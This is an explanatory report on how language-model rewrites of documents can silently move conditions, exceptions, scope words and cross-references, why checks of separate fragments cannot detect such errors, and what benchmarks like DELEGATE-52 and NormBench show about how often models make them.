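# Plausible structural errors in machine-transformed documents and why reviewers miss them

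## What structural errors are, with a worked example

A structural error changes how the parts of a document relate to one another but leaves each part correct when read alone. For example, a condition may keep its exact wording but become attached to a different action, or an exception may move from one rule to a neighbouring one. People who draft laws have worried about such errors for centuries. These errors matter more widely now because language models rewrite, shorten, reformat and translate documents that a person then has to approve. The result usually reads well whether or not a condition has moved.

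A transformation is any machine operation that turns one document into another meant to keep its meaning, and the source is the document before the transformation. A fragment is a phrase, clause, list item or sentence that someone can check on its own against the source. Two ideas from linguistics, attachment and scope, describe much of what can go wrong between fragments. Attachment concerns which word, clause or rule a modifier, condition or exception belongs to. Scope is the stretch of text, or the set of cases, that a condition, a negation or a quantifier (a word such as "all" or "some") applies to. Randall and Solan, in *Legal Ambiguities*, illustrate both with a parking-lot sign: "Only cars and trucks with permits are allowed." If "with permits" attaches to "cars and trucks", it has wide scope and both kinds of vehicle need permits, but if it attaches only to "trucks", it has narrow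 scope and cars can park without one. Judges have disagreed about phrases with this structure. Someone who turns the sign into a list has to choose a reading, and the choice is an error only if the other reading was already clear from the source.

### The agent's permissions

Suppose a company keeps a specification, a document that lays down what a system, organisation or AI model must, may or must not do, for an AI agent that looks after its servers. (An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can act as well as write.) One passage reads:

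> With an engineer's approval, the agent may restart a service or change its configuration. It may read logs at any time.

An employee asks a language model to turn the passage into a list and gets this:

> The agent may:
> - restart a service;
> - change its configuration with an engineer's approval;
> - read logs at any time.

The list keeps every fragment in the source's own words but changes what the approval applies to. In the source, the approval comes before a pair of actions and covers both. This ordinary reading follows the "series-qualifier canon", which Garner sets out in *Bryan Garner on Words*. Under that canon, a modifier before or after a parallel series of nouns or verbs normally applies to the whole series. In the list, semicolons separate the items and the approval is inside the second, so it applies only to that item.

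A reviewer can find what has changed by going through every case, assuming that the agent may do only what the text permits. There are six cases, because each of the three actions can occur with or without approval.

| Action | Engineer's approval | Source | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a service | Yes | Permitted | Permitted |
| Restart a service | No | **Forbidden** | **Permitted** |
| Change its configuration | Yes | Permitted | Permitted |
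| Change its configuration | No | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Read logs | Yes | Permitted | Permitted |
| Read logs | No | Permitted | Permitted |

The versions differ in one row, restarting without approval. If A means approval and an arrow means "requires", the source is (restart → A) and (change → A), while the list keeps only (change → A). The list is therefore strictly weaker. It permits everything the source permits, and it also lets the agent restart without approval, which means interrupting a running service with nobody watching. An employee won't find the difference by testing the new text on cases where approval has been given, or by asking whether the agent still needs approval to change a configuration.

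In the table, "its configuration" is read as the service's configuration in both versions. *Paragraphing*, the Department of Justice Canada's guide for drafters of federal statutes, allows a list item to refer back to the item before it. But "The agent may change its configuration" could also mean the agent's own configuration, so the pronoun has become ambiguous too.

The same guide has a rule that seems to fit this case, but the agent's list satisfies it. Every modifier in a list item must modify either something within that item or the same thing in the opening words as the other items do. One way to test a list is to read it without the divisions and see whether it is grammatical. One faulty example imposes a tax on widgets that are "manufactured and sold in Canada, and is payable by the manufacturer", where "is payable" belongs to the tax, so the sentence is ungrammatical. In the agent's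 list, the approval modifies a verb inside its own item, and with an "and" before the last item the whole list reads as good English. The fault exists only in relation to the source, so a reviewer can't find it by checking the result alone against rules of good form.

Garner and Kimble (2024), in *Essentials for Drafting Clear Legal Rules*, a guide that grew out of their work on the US federal court rules, come closer with their warning against "corrupted lists", in which one item contains material that bears on the entire list. The obvious repair is to lift that material into the opening words. Here that would make a new error, because the approval would then govern the reading of logs as well. It covers two actions out of three, so a correct list has to repeat it or keep the two together:

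> The agent may:
> - with an engineer's approval, restart a service or change its configuration;
> - read logs at any time.

### Invention, alteration and omission

Models also make other mistakes when they transform a document, such as inventing content. A model that wrote "restart a service outside office hours" would have made this mistake. *Same Illness, Different Voice (2026)* describes it in rewrites of patients' own accounts of their illnesses. The rewrites were shorter and sounded more like a clinician, but they also added what a clinical case description "should" contain. In the sample that the study audited, each clinically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by one percentage point.

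A model that wrote "with a manager's approval" would have altered a fact. Such a change can be as small as "may cause" becoming "causes". Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, studies these changes of modality, frequency and precision in scientific prose. A model that dropped the approval would have omitted a fact. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026), which tests whether rewording a problem helps a model solve it, found rewrites so compressed that they lost necessary quantities or constraints and turned a right answer into a wrong one. In all three cases some fragment is new, different or missing, and a patient comparison of fragments can find it.

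A dropped exception is a borderline case. Suppose "Staff may enter the laboratory, except at night" becomes "Staff may enter the laboratory", which still reads perfectly well. This is an omission because a phrase is missing, but it also changes the rule's scope, which now includes the night.

Structural errors are harder to define when the source leaves a limit on its claim unstated. In *Objects Without Morphisms*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models restate mathematical results in the vocabulary of a neighbouring area. A vector space is a module (a more general structure) whose scalars form a field, and the term "vector space" implies that condition. A restatement of "every vector space has a basis" for modules must include the condition explicitly, or it is false, because the integers modulo 2, taken as a module over the integers, have no basis. Some other theorems remain true after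 the same substitution because they hold whether or not the scalars form a field. The researchers coded truth, content and scope separately because a restatement can be true and match the source wherever both apply, yet cover a wider class of objects.

Missing phrases and missing unstated conditions call for different checks. A reviewer who carefully checks each phrase of the source against the transformed document can see that "except at night" is missing. That check misses the loss of an unstated condition because there is no phrase to look for, just as it misses a phrase that has been moved. Studies that count missing phrases and missing unstated conditions together therefore mix errors that this check can catch with errors that it can't.

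### Six classes

The commonest textbook case is a condition attached to the wrong action. In the agent's list the condition shrank from two actions to one. It can also jump from one action to another:

- Before: Nurses may give painkillers, and may give antibiotics if a doctor has signed.
- After: Nurses may give painkillers if a doctor has signed, and may give antibiotics.

Small words such as "not", "all" and "only" change their scope when they move, sometimes by a single place:

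- Before: Editors may delete only drafts.
- After: Only editors may delete drafts.

The first sentence limits what editors can delete, and the second limits who can delete drafts. LawProse's *Placement of "only"* calls "only" probably the most often misplaced modifier in legal and other writing, and says that it modifies whatever directly follows it. Moving "not" can also change a sentence's meaning. An agent that "may decide not to log a request" can choose whether to log it, but an agent that "may not decide to log a request" can't. The order of quantifiers matters too. "For every door there is a key that opens it" describes an ordinary building, while "there is a key that opens every door" describes a master key.

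Steps can change places while each instruction stays accurate:

- Before: Copy the database, then delete the old server.
- After: Delete the old server, then copy the database.

The same thing happens in narrative, where order suggests cause. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of a man who was violent before a break-up and before the woman went out with somebody else. Told in another order, her outing seems to have provoked the violence. They produced many such texts by having a model split summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffling the events by a controlled amount, and having the model write up the new sequence as smooth prose. Human annotators who knew what to look for then checked 200 of the texts. At every level of shuffling, they judged that at least 96% had changed in meaning and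 at least 98% had kept the core events intact.

List items can also fall into new groups:

- Before: The change needs approval from the owner, and from either legal or finance.
- After: The change needs approval from the owner and legal, or from finance.

Finance can now approve the change alone. English conjunctions are little help here. A second article in the Department of Justice Canada series, also titled *Paragraphing*, points out that list items can relate in three ways (all, exactly one, or any combination), while drafters have commonly relied on two conjunctions, "and" and "or".

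An exception under the wrong rule is a misattachment on a larger scale, between whole rules:

- Before: Visitors must sign in. Staff must wear badges, except at weekends.
- After: Visitors must sign in, except at weekends. Staff must wear badges.

Good drafting practice can expose a document to structural errors. Garner and Kimble advise putting a long exception at the end of its rule, in a new sentence that starts with "But", or in a subpart of its own. This helps readers, but it also means that position alone may connect the exception to its rule, and a rewrite that inserts another rule between them breaks that connection.

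A cross-reference, finally, can point somewhere new without changing at all:

- Before: (1) Encrypt backups. (2) Test backups monthly. (3) The manager may waive rule 2.
- After: (1) Test backups monthly. (2) Encrypt backups. (3) The manager may waive rule 2.

The third rule is identical in both versions, but the manager can now waive encryption. Garner and Kimble recommend keeping the familiar numbers of often-cited rules when a revision rearranges the rest, which guards against the same problem in other documents that cite them.

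### Which transformations invite which errors

Turning prose into a list requires deciding which items each shared phrase applies to, so it is easy to attach a condition to the wrong items or to regroup the items. Human drafters make this mistake too. An old federal rule on subpoenas, reprinted by Garner and Kimble, put the court's power to quash a subpoena inside the third item of a list, although the power applied to all three. But lists can also remove ambiguity. The old rule on injunctions left it unclear whether everyone it named had to have received notice, or only the last group. The revised rule puts the notice requirement in the opening words, where it plainly covers every item. Garner and Kimble report that only a handful of the thousands of provisions restyled this way over three decades needed later adjustment. They were consultants on the project and have a stake in its success,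 and committees of specialists spent years on each set of rules. Even so, a text can be restructured without changing its meaning.

Splitting a long sentence carries a different danger because it removes the grammar that shows which idea depends on which, leaving sentence order and words like "the" and "this" to show it. Department of Justice Canada's *Sentence Structure* quotes Sir John Fiennes, once the United Kingdom's chief parliamentary drafter, as saying that the reader then has to work out how one sentence relates to another two sentences away. The article then divides a long provision on dangerous goods into three subsections. The first requires certain foreign shippers to file the name of a qualified agent, the second defines "qualified", and the third makes "the person whose name is filed" legally answerable as the shipper. Only that "the" and the order of the subsections connect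 the third to the first, so further editing could easily break the link. Splitting sentences that contain exceptions or sequences of steps creates the same risk.

The main risk in translation is a change of scope, because languages place negation and quantifiers differently. The French proverb *Tout ce qui brille n'est pas or* means that some glittering things are not gold. Translated word for word into English, it can also mean that nothing that glitters is gold. Wang and colleagues studied rewrites between dialects of mathematics, which are also a kind of translation. Well over half of the rewrites into the more general dialect widened the claim.

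In code and logic, every scope must be explicit, including those that the prose left to common sense. In most programming languages "and" binds more tightly than "or", so a programmer who types the approval rule as "owner and legal or finance" gets the regrouped version unless they add brackets. In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) used language models to convert policy documents, including parts of the EU's AI Act and the US health-privacy rule, into rules that software can enforce. The recurrent failures they list include assigning scope wrongly when the words that determined it were far away or behind a cross-reference, and trouble with nested exceptions and negations. Splitting the source into single sentences produced under-specified rules wherever a clause depended on qualifiers around it, and whole paragraphs worked best.

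Formal notation can also contain a single wrong link. *Putting Meaning Back in Abstract Meaning Representation* (Yuen, Chan and Mishra, 2026) examines programs that convert sentences into graphs of who did what to whom. For "The teacher asked the student to leave", a leading program produced a graph with the right people and actions but linked "leave" to the teacher instead of the student.

These pairings of transformation and error are based on how each transformation works and on the failures that researchers and drafters describe. None of these sources compares error rates across all four transformations on the same documents.

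### How studies count errors

Most of the evidence on structural errors comes from benchmarks and from experiments with planted errors. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, which researchers use to compare models or checking methods. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) built one from 2,183 pairs of mathematical statements. Each pair has a statement in ordinary language and a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Labels record whether the Lean version changes the original's meaning, for instance by swapping quantifiers or dropping a hypothesis.

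A planted error is one that researchers deliberately put into a document so that they can count who finds it. Kaliutau planted a single change in texts on 80 topics and kept the altered sentence word for word while the prose around it changed, so he always knew where the error was.

Two numbers describe a checker's performance. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of errors that a reviewer or tool finds. The false-alarm rate is the share of error-free texts that it wrongly flags. Neither number means much alone, since a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Mohammad and Sheikh's proposed method found 89.6% of the drifted statements, with a false-alarm rate of 3.0%. At fixed rates like these, a reviewer spends a larger share of their time on false alarms when errors are rarer. If 50 of 1,000 statements have drifted, the method finds about 45 of them and also flags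 about 28 of the 950 sound ones, so nearly four in ten flags are mistaken. If 500 have drifted, about 448 of some 463 flags are correct.

Wang and colleagues tested their own scoring method on 28 planted errors and 28 untouched texts. It caught every error and flagged none of the untouched texts. Because the test was so small, this result is still compatible with a true detection rate of about 88%.

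Planting errors sacrifices some realism. Mohammad and Sheikh generated their faulty statements by mechanical rule because those a language model wrote were often nonsense or wrong in several ways at once. A rule gives clean labels, but it produces only the errors its designer thought of. A reviewer who does well on those may do worse on the errors that models make unprompted.

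## Why checking each part separately cannot find them

Many methods of checking a long text split it into individual statements, look for support for each one in the source, and add up the results. FactScore, an influential method for judging text written by language models, works this way. Small statements are easy to verify, and an unsupported one shows where the problem is. But splitting the text discards anything the document conveys through its arrangement.

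### The argument

A check is fragment-based if its verdict depends only on which fragments a document contains and how many times each appears, regardless of their arrangement. Suppose a faulty version of a document has the same fragments as a faithful copy of the source, but in a different arrangement. A fragment-based check gives both the same verdict, so it either passes both and misses the error, or flags both and raises a false alarm on the faithful copy.

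In the nurses' rule from the previous section, moving "if a doctor has signed" from the antibiotics to the painkillers leaves the list of fragments unchanged. A check that judges each fragment separately therefore can't distinguish the two versions, even if it judges every fragment perfectly. If the check involves chance, it flags both versions with equal probability, so its detection rate on such pairs equals its false-alarm rate, which is no better than guessing.

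Zheng and colleagues measured this on their reshuffled stories as the probability that a checker scores a faithful text above a faulty one, where 50% is chance. FactScore, using GPT-4o mini, averaged 50.45%, while the same model reached 64.23% when it judged each text as a whole. Methods that verify whole sentences reached at most 56.63%, and the researchers suggest that they did slightly better than FactScore because they check larger pieces. Adding a comparison of event order to a fact-by-fact check raised the result to 65.25%. Today's models are much stronger and may well do better on whole texts, but a stronger model inside FactScore still couldn't detect the reshuffling if the separate facts carried no information about order.

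The argument concerns what a check can distinguish in principle. It does not show how often language models make structural errors, or how well people and tools detect them in practice, since few people or tools look only at fragments.

### Larger fragments

A checker can also make the fragments bigger. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) discusses a sentence that gives France's population as 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments. The bare fact "France has a population of 64.5 million" loses the date and the exclusion. But if the checker keeps the sentence whole, one wrong year makes the entire claim count as false. TriQua's method stores the bare fact with labelled qualifiers for the date and the exclusion. If a condition moves to another action, the fragment changes, and a check can catch the difference.

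This works only for the relations that the fragments record. In TriQua, a qualifier can modify the core fact but not another qualifier, so there is no direct way to attach an exception to a condition, as in "with a pass, which is unnecessary on Sundays". The scoring step also separates core facts from their qualifiers, counts each as a unit and merges duplicates. The agent's permissions in the previous section therefore yield the same units before and after the approval requirement changes from covering two actions to covering one. Only the step before scoring, where a language model compares each complete fact with reference text, could catch the change.

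Liu and colleagues tested their scores against human scores on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. They found a correlation of 0.893 using their main model, compared with 0.892 for a rival method that uses facts without qualifiers. But the human scores were the share of atomic facts that had support, so catching structural errors could hardly improve a method's result on this test.

A check can also use larger fragments, comparing every run of, say, four neighbouring words with the runs in the source. Because the runs overlap, this covers some of the arrangement. Its exact limit is known from work on sequences of symbols, which Kontorovich and Trachtenberg (2012) review and extend in *Efficiently decoding strings from their shingles*. A shingle is a run of a fixed length. For example, "katana" and "kanata" have the same five two-letter shingles: ka, at, ta, an and na. Esko Ukkonen conjectured,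 and Pavel Pevzner proved, that two sequences with the same shingles can always be turned into each other using two kinds of move. One swaps two stretches that lie between identical surroundings, which need to be only one symbol shorter than the shingle. The other applies only to sequences that end the same way they begin.

Rules with repeated wording provide such surroundings:

- Before: Staff may enter the laboratory only with a pass. Visitors may enter the library only with a guide.
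- After: Staff may enter the library only with a pass. Visitors may enter the laboratory only with a guide.

Every run of four words in one version also occurs in the other. Runs of five expose the swap, because "Staff may enter the laboratory" occurs only in the original. If the shared wording on each side were ten words long, even runs of eleven would miss it. Kontorovich and Trachtenberg cite results showing that runs can usually determine a whole random sequence once their length is roughly the logarithm of the sequence's length. But specifications are far from random, and good drafters repeat their wording on purpose.

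A reviewer who compares two documents one sentence at a time checks each sentence in isolation from the ones around it. They can catch a condition that moves within a sentence, but they will miss an exception such as "But this does not apply at weekends" if the whole sentence moves from one rule to the next.

### How fast the readings multiply

Even a short sentence can have several structures. *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity* (Church and Patil, 1982) gives the example "Put the block in the box on the table". This can mean that the block in the box should go on the table, or that the block should go into the box on the table. Adding "in the kitchen" gives five readings, and adding a fourth prepositional phrase gives fourteen.

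The same numbers count the ways to bracket items joined in sequence. Three items have two bracketings, (A B) C and A (B C). For four items, pick the join that divides the whole sequence in two, then bracket each side separately. The first join leaves one item and three, which gives two ways. The middle join leaves two pairs, which gives one way, and the last join gives two more, for a total of five. Five items give 5 + 2 + 2 + 5 = 14. These are the Catalan numbers, and for n joins the formula is

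C(2n, n) − C(2n, n − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With nine joins there are 4,862 bracketings. Church and Patil found that their sentence-analysis program produced exactly that many structures for a sentence with nine prepositional phrases.

Most of these structures do no harm. "Bread and milk and eggs" means the same however someone groups it, and common sense rules out many other readings. Trouble comes when the joining words differ, as in "A or B if C". Suppose a shop refunds goods that are "faulty or unopened if the customer has a receipt". The two bracketings are:

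- **(A or B) if C.** The shop refunds faulty goods and unopened goods, and the customer needs a receipt in either case.
- **A or (B if C).** The shop refunds faulty goods with or without a receipt, and refunds unopened goods only with one.

### Testing what the document permits

A reviewer can also try specific cases instead of comparing the wording, as with the agent's permissions. Software testers have studied how to choose such cases for decades, because programs contain many conditions like the shop's. *Fault Classes and Error Detection in Specification Based Testing* (Kuhn, 1998) lists regrouping among the standard kinds of fault, under the name "associative shift fault". Its example is "x and (y or z)" turning into "(x and y) or z", which is the change from the shop's stricter rule to its looser one. A test case reveals a fault only if the two versions give different answers, which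 happens in two of the eight possible cases for the refund rule.

| Receipt | Unopened | Faulty | Receipt needed for all refunds | Receipt needed only for unopened goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Refund | Refund |
| Yes | Yes | No | Refund | Refund |
| Yes | No | Yes | Refund | Refund |
| Yes | No | No | No refund | No refund |
| No | Yes | Yes | **No refund** | **Refund** |
| No | Yes | No | No refund | No refund |
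| No | No | Yes | **No refund** | **Refund** |
| No | No | No | No refund | No refund |

The two cases in eight where the rules disagree can be rare in practice, because real cases don't arrive in equal numbers. Suppose that one returned item in ten is faulty, and that a fifth of the customers who return faulty items have no receipt. The rules then disagree on 2% of returns. Testers call this share the failure rate, which *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) defines as the proportion of all possible inputs that cause a failure. A randomly chosen return has a 98% chance of missing the disagreement, so a hundred independent ones all miss it with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%. It takes 149 to bring the risk below 5%. If the rules disagreed on only 0.2% of returns, a hundred random tests would miss the error 82% of the time. The tester doesn't know the rate in advance, so a hundred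 tests without a failure are only limited evidence that the rules agree.

Trying each of the eight combinations once is certain to find the error. For a longer document, a reviewer can test every condition against every action. Say there are ten actions and five conditions, and each action requires some of the conditions. The reviewer takes each action in turn, leaves one condition unmet, meets the other four, and asks whether the document still permits the action. If it does, it doesn't require that condition for that action. Fifty such questions show which conditions each action requires, so they will reveal any condition that has moved. Fifty random tests would have a 36% chance of missing an error that changes the answer in 2% of cases. The reviewer has to take the correct answers from the source, because answers taken from the new text would match it even where it is wrong.

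This shortcut works only when each condition is a plain requirement. Once "or" or a nested exception connects the conditions, the reviewer has to test combinations of them. In theory, distinguishing a rule with n conditions from every possible alternative takes 2^n tests, according to *Generating Minimal Fault Detecting Test Suites for General Boolean Specifications* (Gargantini and Fraser, 2011). The paper cites flight software in which a single rule had 30 or more conditions, which would take over a billion tests.

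Testers therefore use smaller sets, and some of these miss regroupings. The aviation standard for safety-critical software requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Kuhn shows that four tests are enough to meet this standard for a rule of the same form as the shop's stricter one. Three have a receipt, with goods that are only unopened, only faulty, or neither. The fourth has no receipt, and the standard lets the tester choose either unopened or faulty goods. But as the table shows, only the test with faulty goods reveals that the rule has changed.

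Gargantini and Fraser applied tests of this kind to 19 rules from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The tests caught 93% of the regroupings and every fault in six other classes, including missing and reversed conditions, but only 58% of the faults that added an alternative to a condition. In the earlier experiments that Kuhn reviews, tests caught regroupings less often than faults in the four other classes, though he calls this class less well defined and says that the result depends on which regroupings the tester picks. Gargantini and Fraser's own method finds the cases where a correct rule and a faulty version differ, and picks a test from among them. This guarantees detection, but only of faults that someone has listed. Every regrouping in their full set of 26 rules changed the outcome in at least one case.

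Choosing tests at random can work about as well as choosing them by category. *STADS* (2018), which models software testing on the discovery of new species, recounts experiments in which dividing the possible inputs into groups and sampling from each found about as many errors as random testing. Later work showed that the result depends on how likely an input in each group is to reveal an error. Crossing conditions with actions has an advantage here because the groups follow the document's structure. Within each group, the two versions either always agree or always differ, so one test per group is enough.

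### Whether context gives the answer away

Careful readers consider a rule's purpose as well as its parts, so they can work out what the author must have meant when the wrong reading is absurd. If "take an umbrella if it rains, and lock the door" becomes "take an umbrella, and lock the door if it rains", most readers will suspect a mistake, because people lock their doors in dry weather too. Other parts of the document can also help. A later clause promising refunds for all faulty goods would expose a change to the shop's rule.

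Without such a clause, both of the shop's rules are sensible, since one guards against fraud and the other is kinder to customers with defective goods. A transformed document may also state the wrong rule clearly, leaving no ambiguity for context to resolve.

Meaning influences how readers interpret ambiguous wording less than the objection implies. Randall and Solan asked 63 people about sentences such as "Athletes and photographers with their gear waited by the van". In 89.4% of answers, people applied the modifier (here, "with their gear") to both groups. When "gear" was changed to "cameras", which suits photographers better, the figure was still 77.8%.

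Courts have more time and context, and they still disagree. In *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court split over a list of three sexual offences that ended with "involving a minor or ward". The majority applied those words only to the last offence, and compared the list to a baseball manager's request for a catcher, a shortstop, or a pitcher from last year's champions. Justice Kagan dissented and applied them to all three. She pointed out that a client who wants a house, condo or apartment in New York would be annoyed to hear about condos in Maryland.

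A 1975 California case depended on a phrase very close to "A or B if C". The law allowed schools to dismiss a teacher for "conviction of a felony or of any crime involving moral turpitude". The teacher Theodor Judge had a felony conviction for growing a marijuana plant at home. The courts applied "involving moral turpitude" to felonies too, decided that growing the plant did not involve moral turpitude, and let him keep his job. Randall and Solan think the grammar and the purpose of the law both favour the other reading, under which any felony is enough for dismissal.

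## Benchmarks: how often language models make structural errors

Checking fragments can't find structural errors, but that matters in practice only if language models make them. Five studies from 2026 give evidence of how often they do, using tests on long chains of edits, legal rules with exceptions, formal software specifications, facts that other statements depend on, and small code repairs. The legal study comes closest to a direct rate, with annotators finding the right structure in only 40% of a model's drafts. The other scores mix structural errors with omissions, wrong figures and invented content, so they indicate the rate only roughly.

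### Twenty edits in a row

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, a benchmark built around edits that a model can undo. The model first receives a document with an instruction, such as to split an accounting ledger into one file per expense category. In a fresh session, it receives the result with the opposite instruction, to merge the files into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so the researchers can measure the damage by comparing the document before and after, without writing out the correct answer to each edit. They chained ten of these round trips together, for a total of 20 edits.

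The documents are real and come from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and recipes. Most are a few pages long. The model also receives related files that it doesn't need, as it might in an office.

For each field, the researchers wrote a parser, which breaks a document into its elements, and a formula that compares two sets of elements. A recipe becomes ingredients, steps and tips, which make up 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. Shuffling the ingredients doesn't affect the score either, which is sensible for a recipe, but the benchmark detects ordering errors only where a parser checks for them. The researchers tested each parser by deleting parts of a document and confirming that the score fell at least in proportion. A parser could pass that test and still miss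 a condition that had moved from one step to another.

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The three best at the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) lost an average of 25% of the content over 20 edits, and the average loss for all 19 was 50%. After a single round trip, the same three models scored between 94% and 97%. Of the 19 models, 17 kept Python code intact, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the researchers' threshold of 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. GPT 5.2 did worse on ordinary prose than on repetitive, heavily formatted files. Specifications are mostly prose, so they may be harder for models to edit accurately.

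Models also did worse on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 had preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a short word or part of a longer one) but only 60% of documents ten times as long. Giving models tools to read and write files and run code didn't help, though the researchers used a basic set-up and expect better ones are possible.

The newest model in the test dates from March 2026, and scores had been rising fast until then, so current models may well do better. A November 2024 version of GPT 4o scored 14.7%, and 16 months later GPT 5.4 scored 71.5%.

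### What the lost 25% consists of

At least 80% of every model's loss came from critical failures, which Laban and colleagues define as a fall of ten points or more in one round trip. In other rounds the models returned the document almost perfectly. By the end of 20 edits, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT 5.4's had included at least one critical failure. Several clean edits therefore give a reviewer little reason to trust the next one.

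However, a structural error would rarely be large enough to count as critical. If a recipe has 20 steps of equal weight, getting one completely wrong lowers the score by two points. Moving an exception from one rule to another in a long specification would lower the score about as little, however much harm it could do. Large failures account for most of the total, but that is almost no evidence of how common small ones are.

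The researchers also divided the loss into deletion and corruption by counting elements. Suppose a recipe with 20 steps comes back with 18 and scores 75%. A tenth of the steps are missing, so ten points of the loss count as deletion, and the other 15 count as corruption of the remaining steps. Deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for the weak models GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The stronger models' errors are probably harder to notice, because corruption, unlike deletion, doesn't necessarily shorten the document.

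Moving a condition doesn't change the number of elements, so any loss it causes counts as corruption. A wrong number or an invented ingredient also counts as corruption. In a separate analysis, the researchers gave individual failures one of 11 labels, including "reordering" and "structure change", then merged the labels into the same two groups. They reported that corruption made up 65% of the failures but gave no separate figures for the two structural labels, so structural errors could make up most of that 65% or very little of it.

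There is weak evidence that rearranging a document is harder for models than changing it locally. The researchers tagged each editing task with the operations it needs and ran nearly 15,000 single round trips with GPT 5.2. Scores were lower for tasks that involved splitting and merging or sorting content into classes, where content can end up in the wrong place, and higher for tasks that involved changing strings of text. The correlations were tiny, though. Splitting and merging had a correlation of −0.08 with scores, which explains less than 1% of the variation, and the researchers call the analysis preliminary because it used only one model. Average scores also fell from 94% for tasks with one operation to 83% for tasks with five, but the correlation with the number of operations was even weaker, at −0.04.

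Ready-made measures of similarity would have missed most of this. Laban and colleagues compared their parsers' scores with several alternatives on 9,851 results. The most useful comparison is limited to results whose length stayed within 20% of the original's, because large losses of text are easy to notice. On these, measures based on shared wording had a correlation of about 0.40 with the parsers' scores. GPT 5.4, which the researchers asked to judge whether the two versions meant the same, reached 0.47. Squaring these correlations shows that shared wording accounted for about 16% of the variation in the parsers' scores and GPT 5.4 for about 22%. The model tended to be too generous to documents that looked right but contained serious errors.

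A good round-trip score doesn't guarantee that the intermediate document was right. The researchers point out that a model can do the first edit badly in a way that happens to be easy to reverse. When they checked a sample of 12,409 edits, they found that models had attempted only part of the instruction in about one case in six. These partial edits probably make the scores slightly too high.

### Quoting a rule and linking its parts

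NormBench comes much closer to measuring structural errors. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Statute to Control Flow*, collected 2,290 provisions from Chinese law, US tax law, the EU's data-protection regulation and company policies. They asked models to turn each provision into a tree that shows which exception limits which rule. Take these two sentences: "Visitors must sign in. This does not apply at weekends, unless the building is hosting an event." The tree has three levels:

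- Rule: visitors must sign in.
  - Exception: at weekends.
    - Exception to the exception: when the building is hosting an event.

If a model attaches the event to the main rule instead, nobody has to sign in during an event, even on a Tuesday. All three phrases are still there and match the source. Each part of a NormBench tree also points to the exact words it came from, so the researchers can score quoting and linking separately.

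| Model | Quotes supported by the source | Right parts found | Right links |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.793 | 0.420 | 0.215 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.773 | 0.452 | 0.246 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.707 | 0.429 | 0.228 |

The scores run from 0 to 1, and those for parts and links are F1 scores, which combine the share of correct items that a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct. Chen and colleagues conclude that models are good at finding the relevant text but bad at working out how it fits together. They warn that the quotes can make a faulty tree look reliable.

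The table supports the warning better than it supports the conclusion. A quote counts as supported if it occurs in the source, even if it is the wrong quote. The middle column shows that models often picked the wrong parts, and a link presumably counts only if the parts at both ends are right. A model that found each part 45% of the time would then get about 20% of the links (0.45 × 0.45), even if it correctly connected every part it found. The actual link scores are slightly higher. This calculation is rough, because an F1 score isn't a probability and errors in neighbouring parts tend to occur together, but it shows that choosing the wrong parts could explain much of the gap between quoting and linking. Invalid output also scored zero on structure, and the three models completed only 77% to 84% of the tasks.

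The results for nested exceptions are stronger evidence of a problem with attachment. GPT-5.2's link score was 0.22 for rules without exceptions, 0.18 for rules with one level of exceptions, and 0.07 for rules whose exceptions had their own exceptions. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell less, from 0.24 to 0.17 to 0.13. The models reproduced the bare outline of the exceptions at least as well in nested rules as in simple ones. They seemed to detect the exception to an exception but attach it to the wrong words.

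Some errors in NormBench are omissions. In passages that contained an exception, GPT-5.2 recovered 57% of the words that introduce one, and Claude Opus 4.5 recovered 64%. A missed exception can't have the right links, and the benchmark's link score doesn't separate missed exceptions from misplaced ones. The researchers' term for the problem, "silent scope omission", covers models that drop a nested exception.

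The researchers also compared the trees that a model built from a Chinese provision and from its official English translation. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about the same in the two languages on general resemblance to the correct tree (0.65 and 0.66). But its two trees for the same provision often differed, with an average agreement score of only 0.38, and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.30. Low accuracy explains part of this, because two trees that each contain many mistakes will seldom match. The translations seem to explain another part. When the researchers inspected mismatched pairs, they found cases where the official translation had loosened the structure before the model read it. Provisos that clearly belonged to an exception in Chinese had become free-standing conditions in English, and list items had moved or merged.

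### How many drafts had the right structure

The 40% figure comes from how Chen and colleagues made the benchmark. A language model drafted a tree for each provision, and six annotators with legal training corrected it. In a sample of 200 drafts, 80 were structurally correct. Given the sample size, the true share is probably between 33% and 47%. The share of correct drafts was lower for the hardest material, at 25% for nested exceptions, 22% for provisions with cross-references and 18% for overlapping rules.

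This is a high error rate, but it doesn't apply directly to everyday rewriting. To build a tree, a model has to specify what every condition belongs to. A model that only rewords a paragraph can often keep the original order and leave the reader to work that out. The sample also came from a collection with many exceptions, because the researchers prioritized provisions that contain them. The figure is most relevant to people who use a model to turn policies into code or decision rules, because that work also requires specifying what each condition belongs to.

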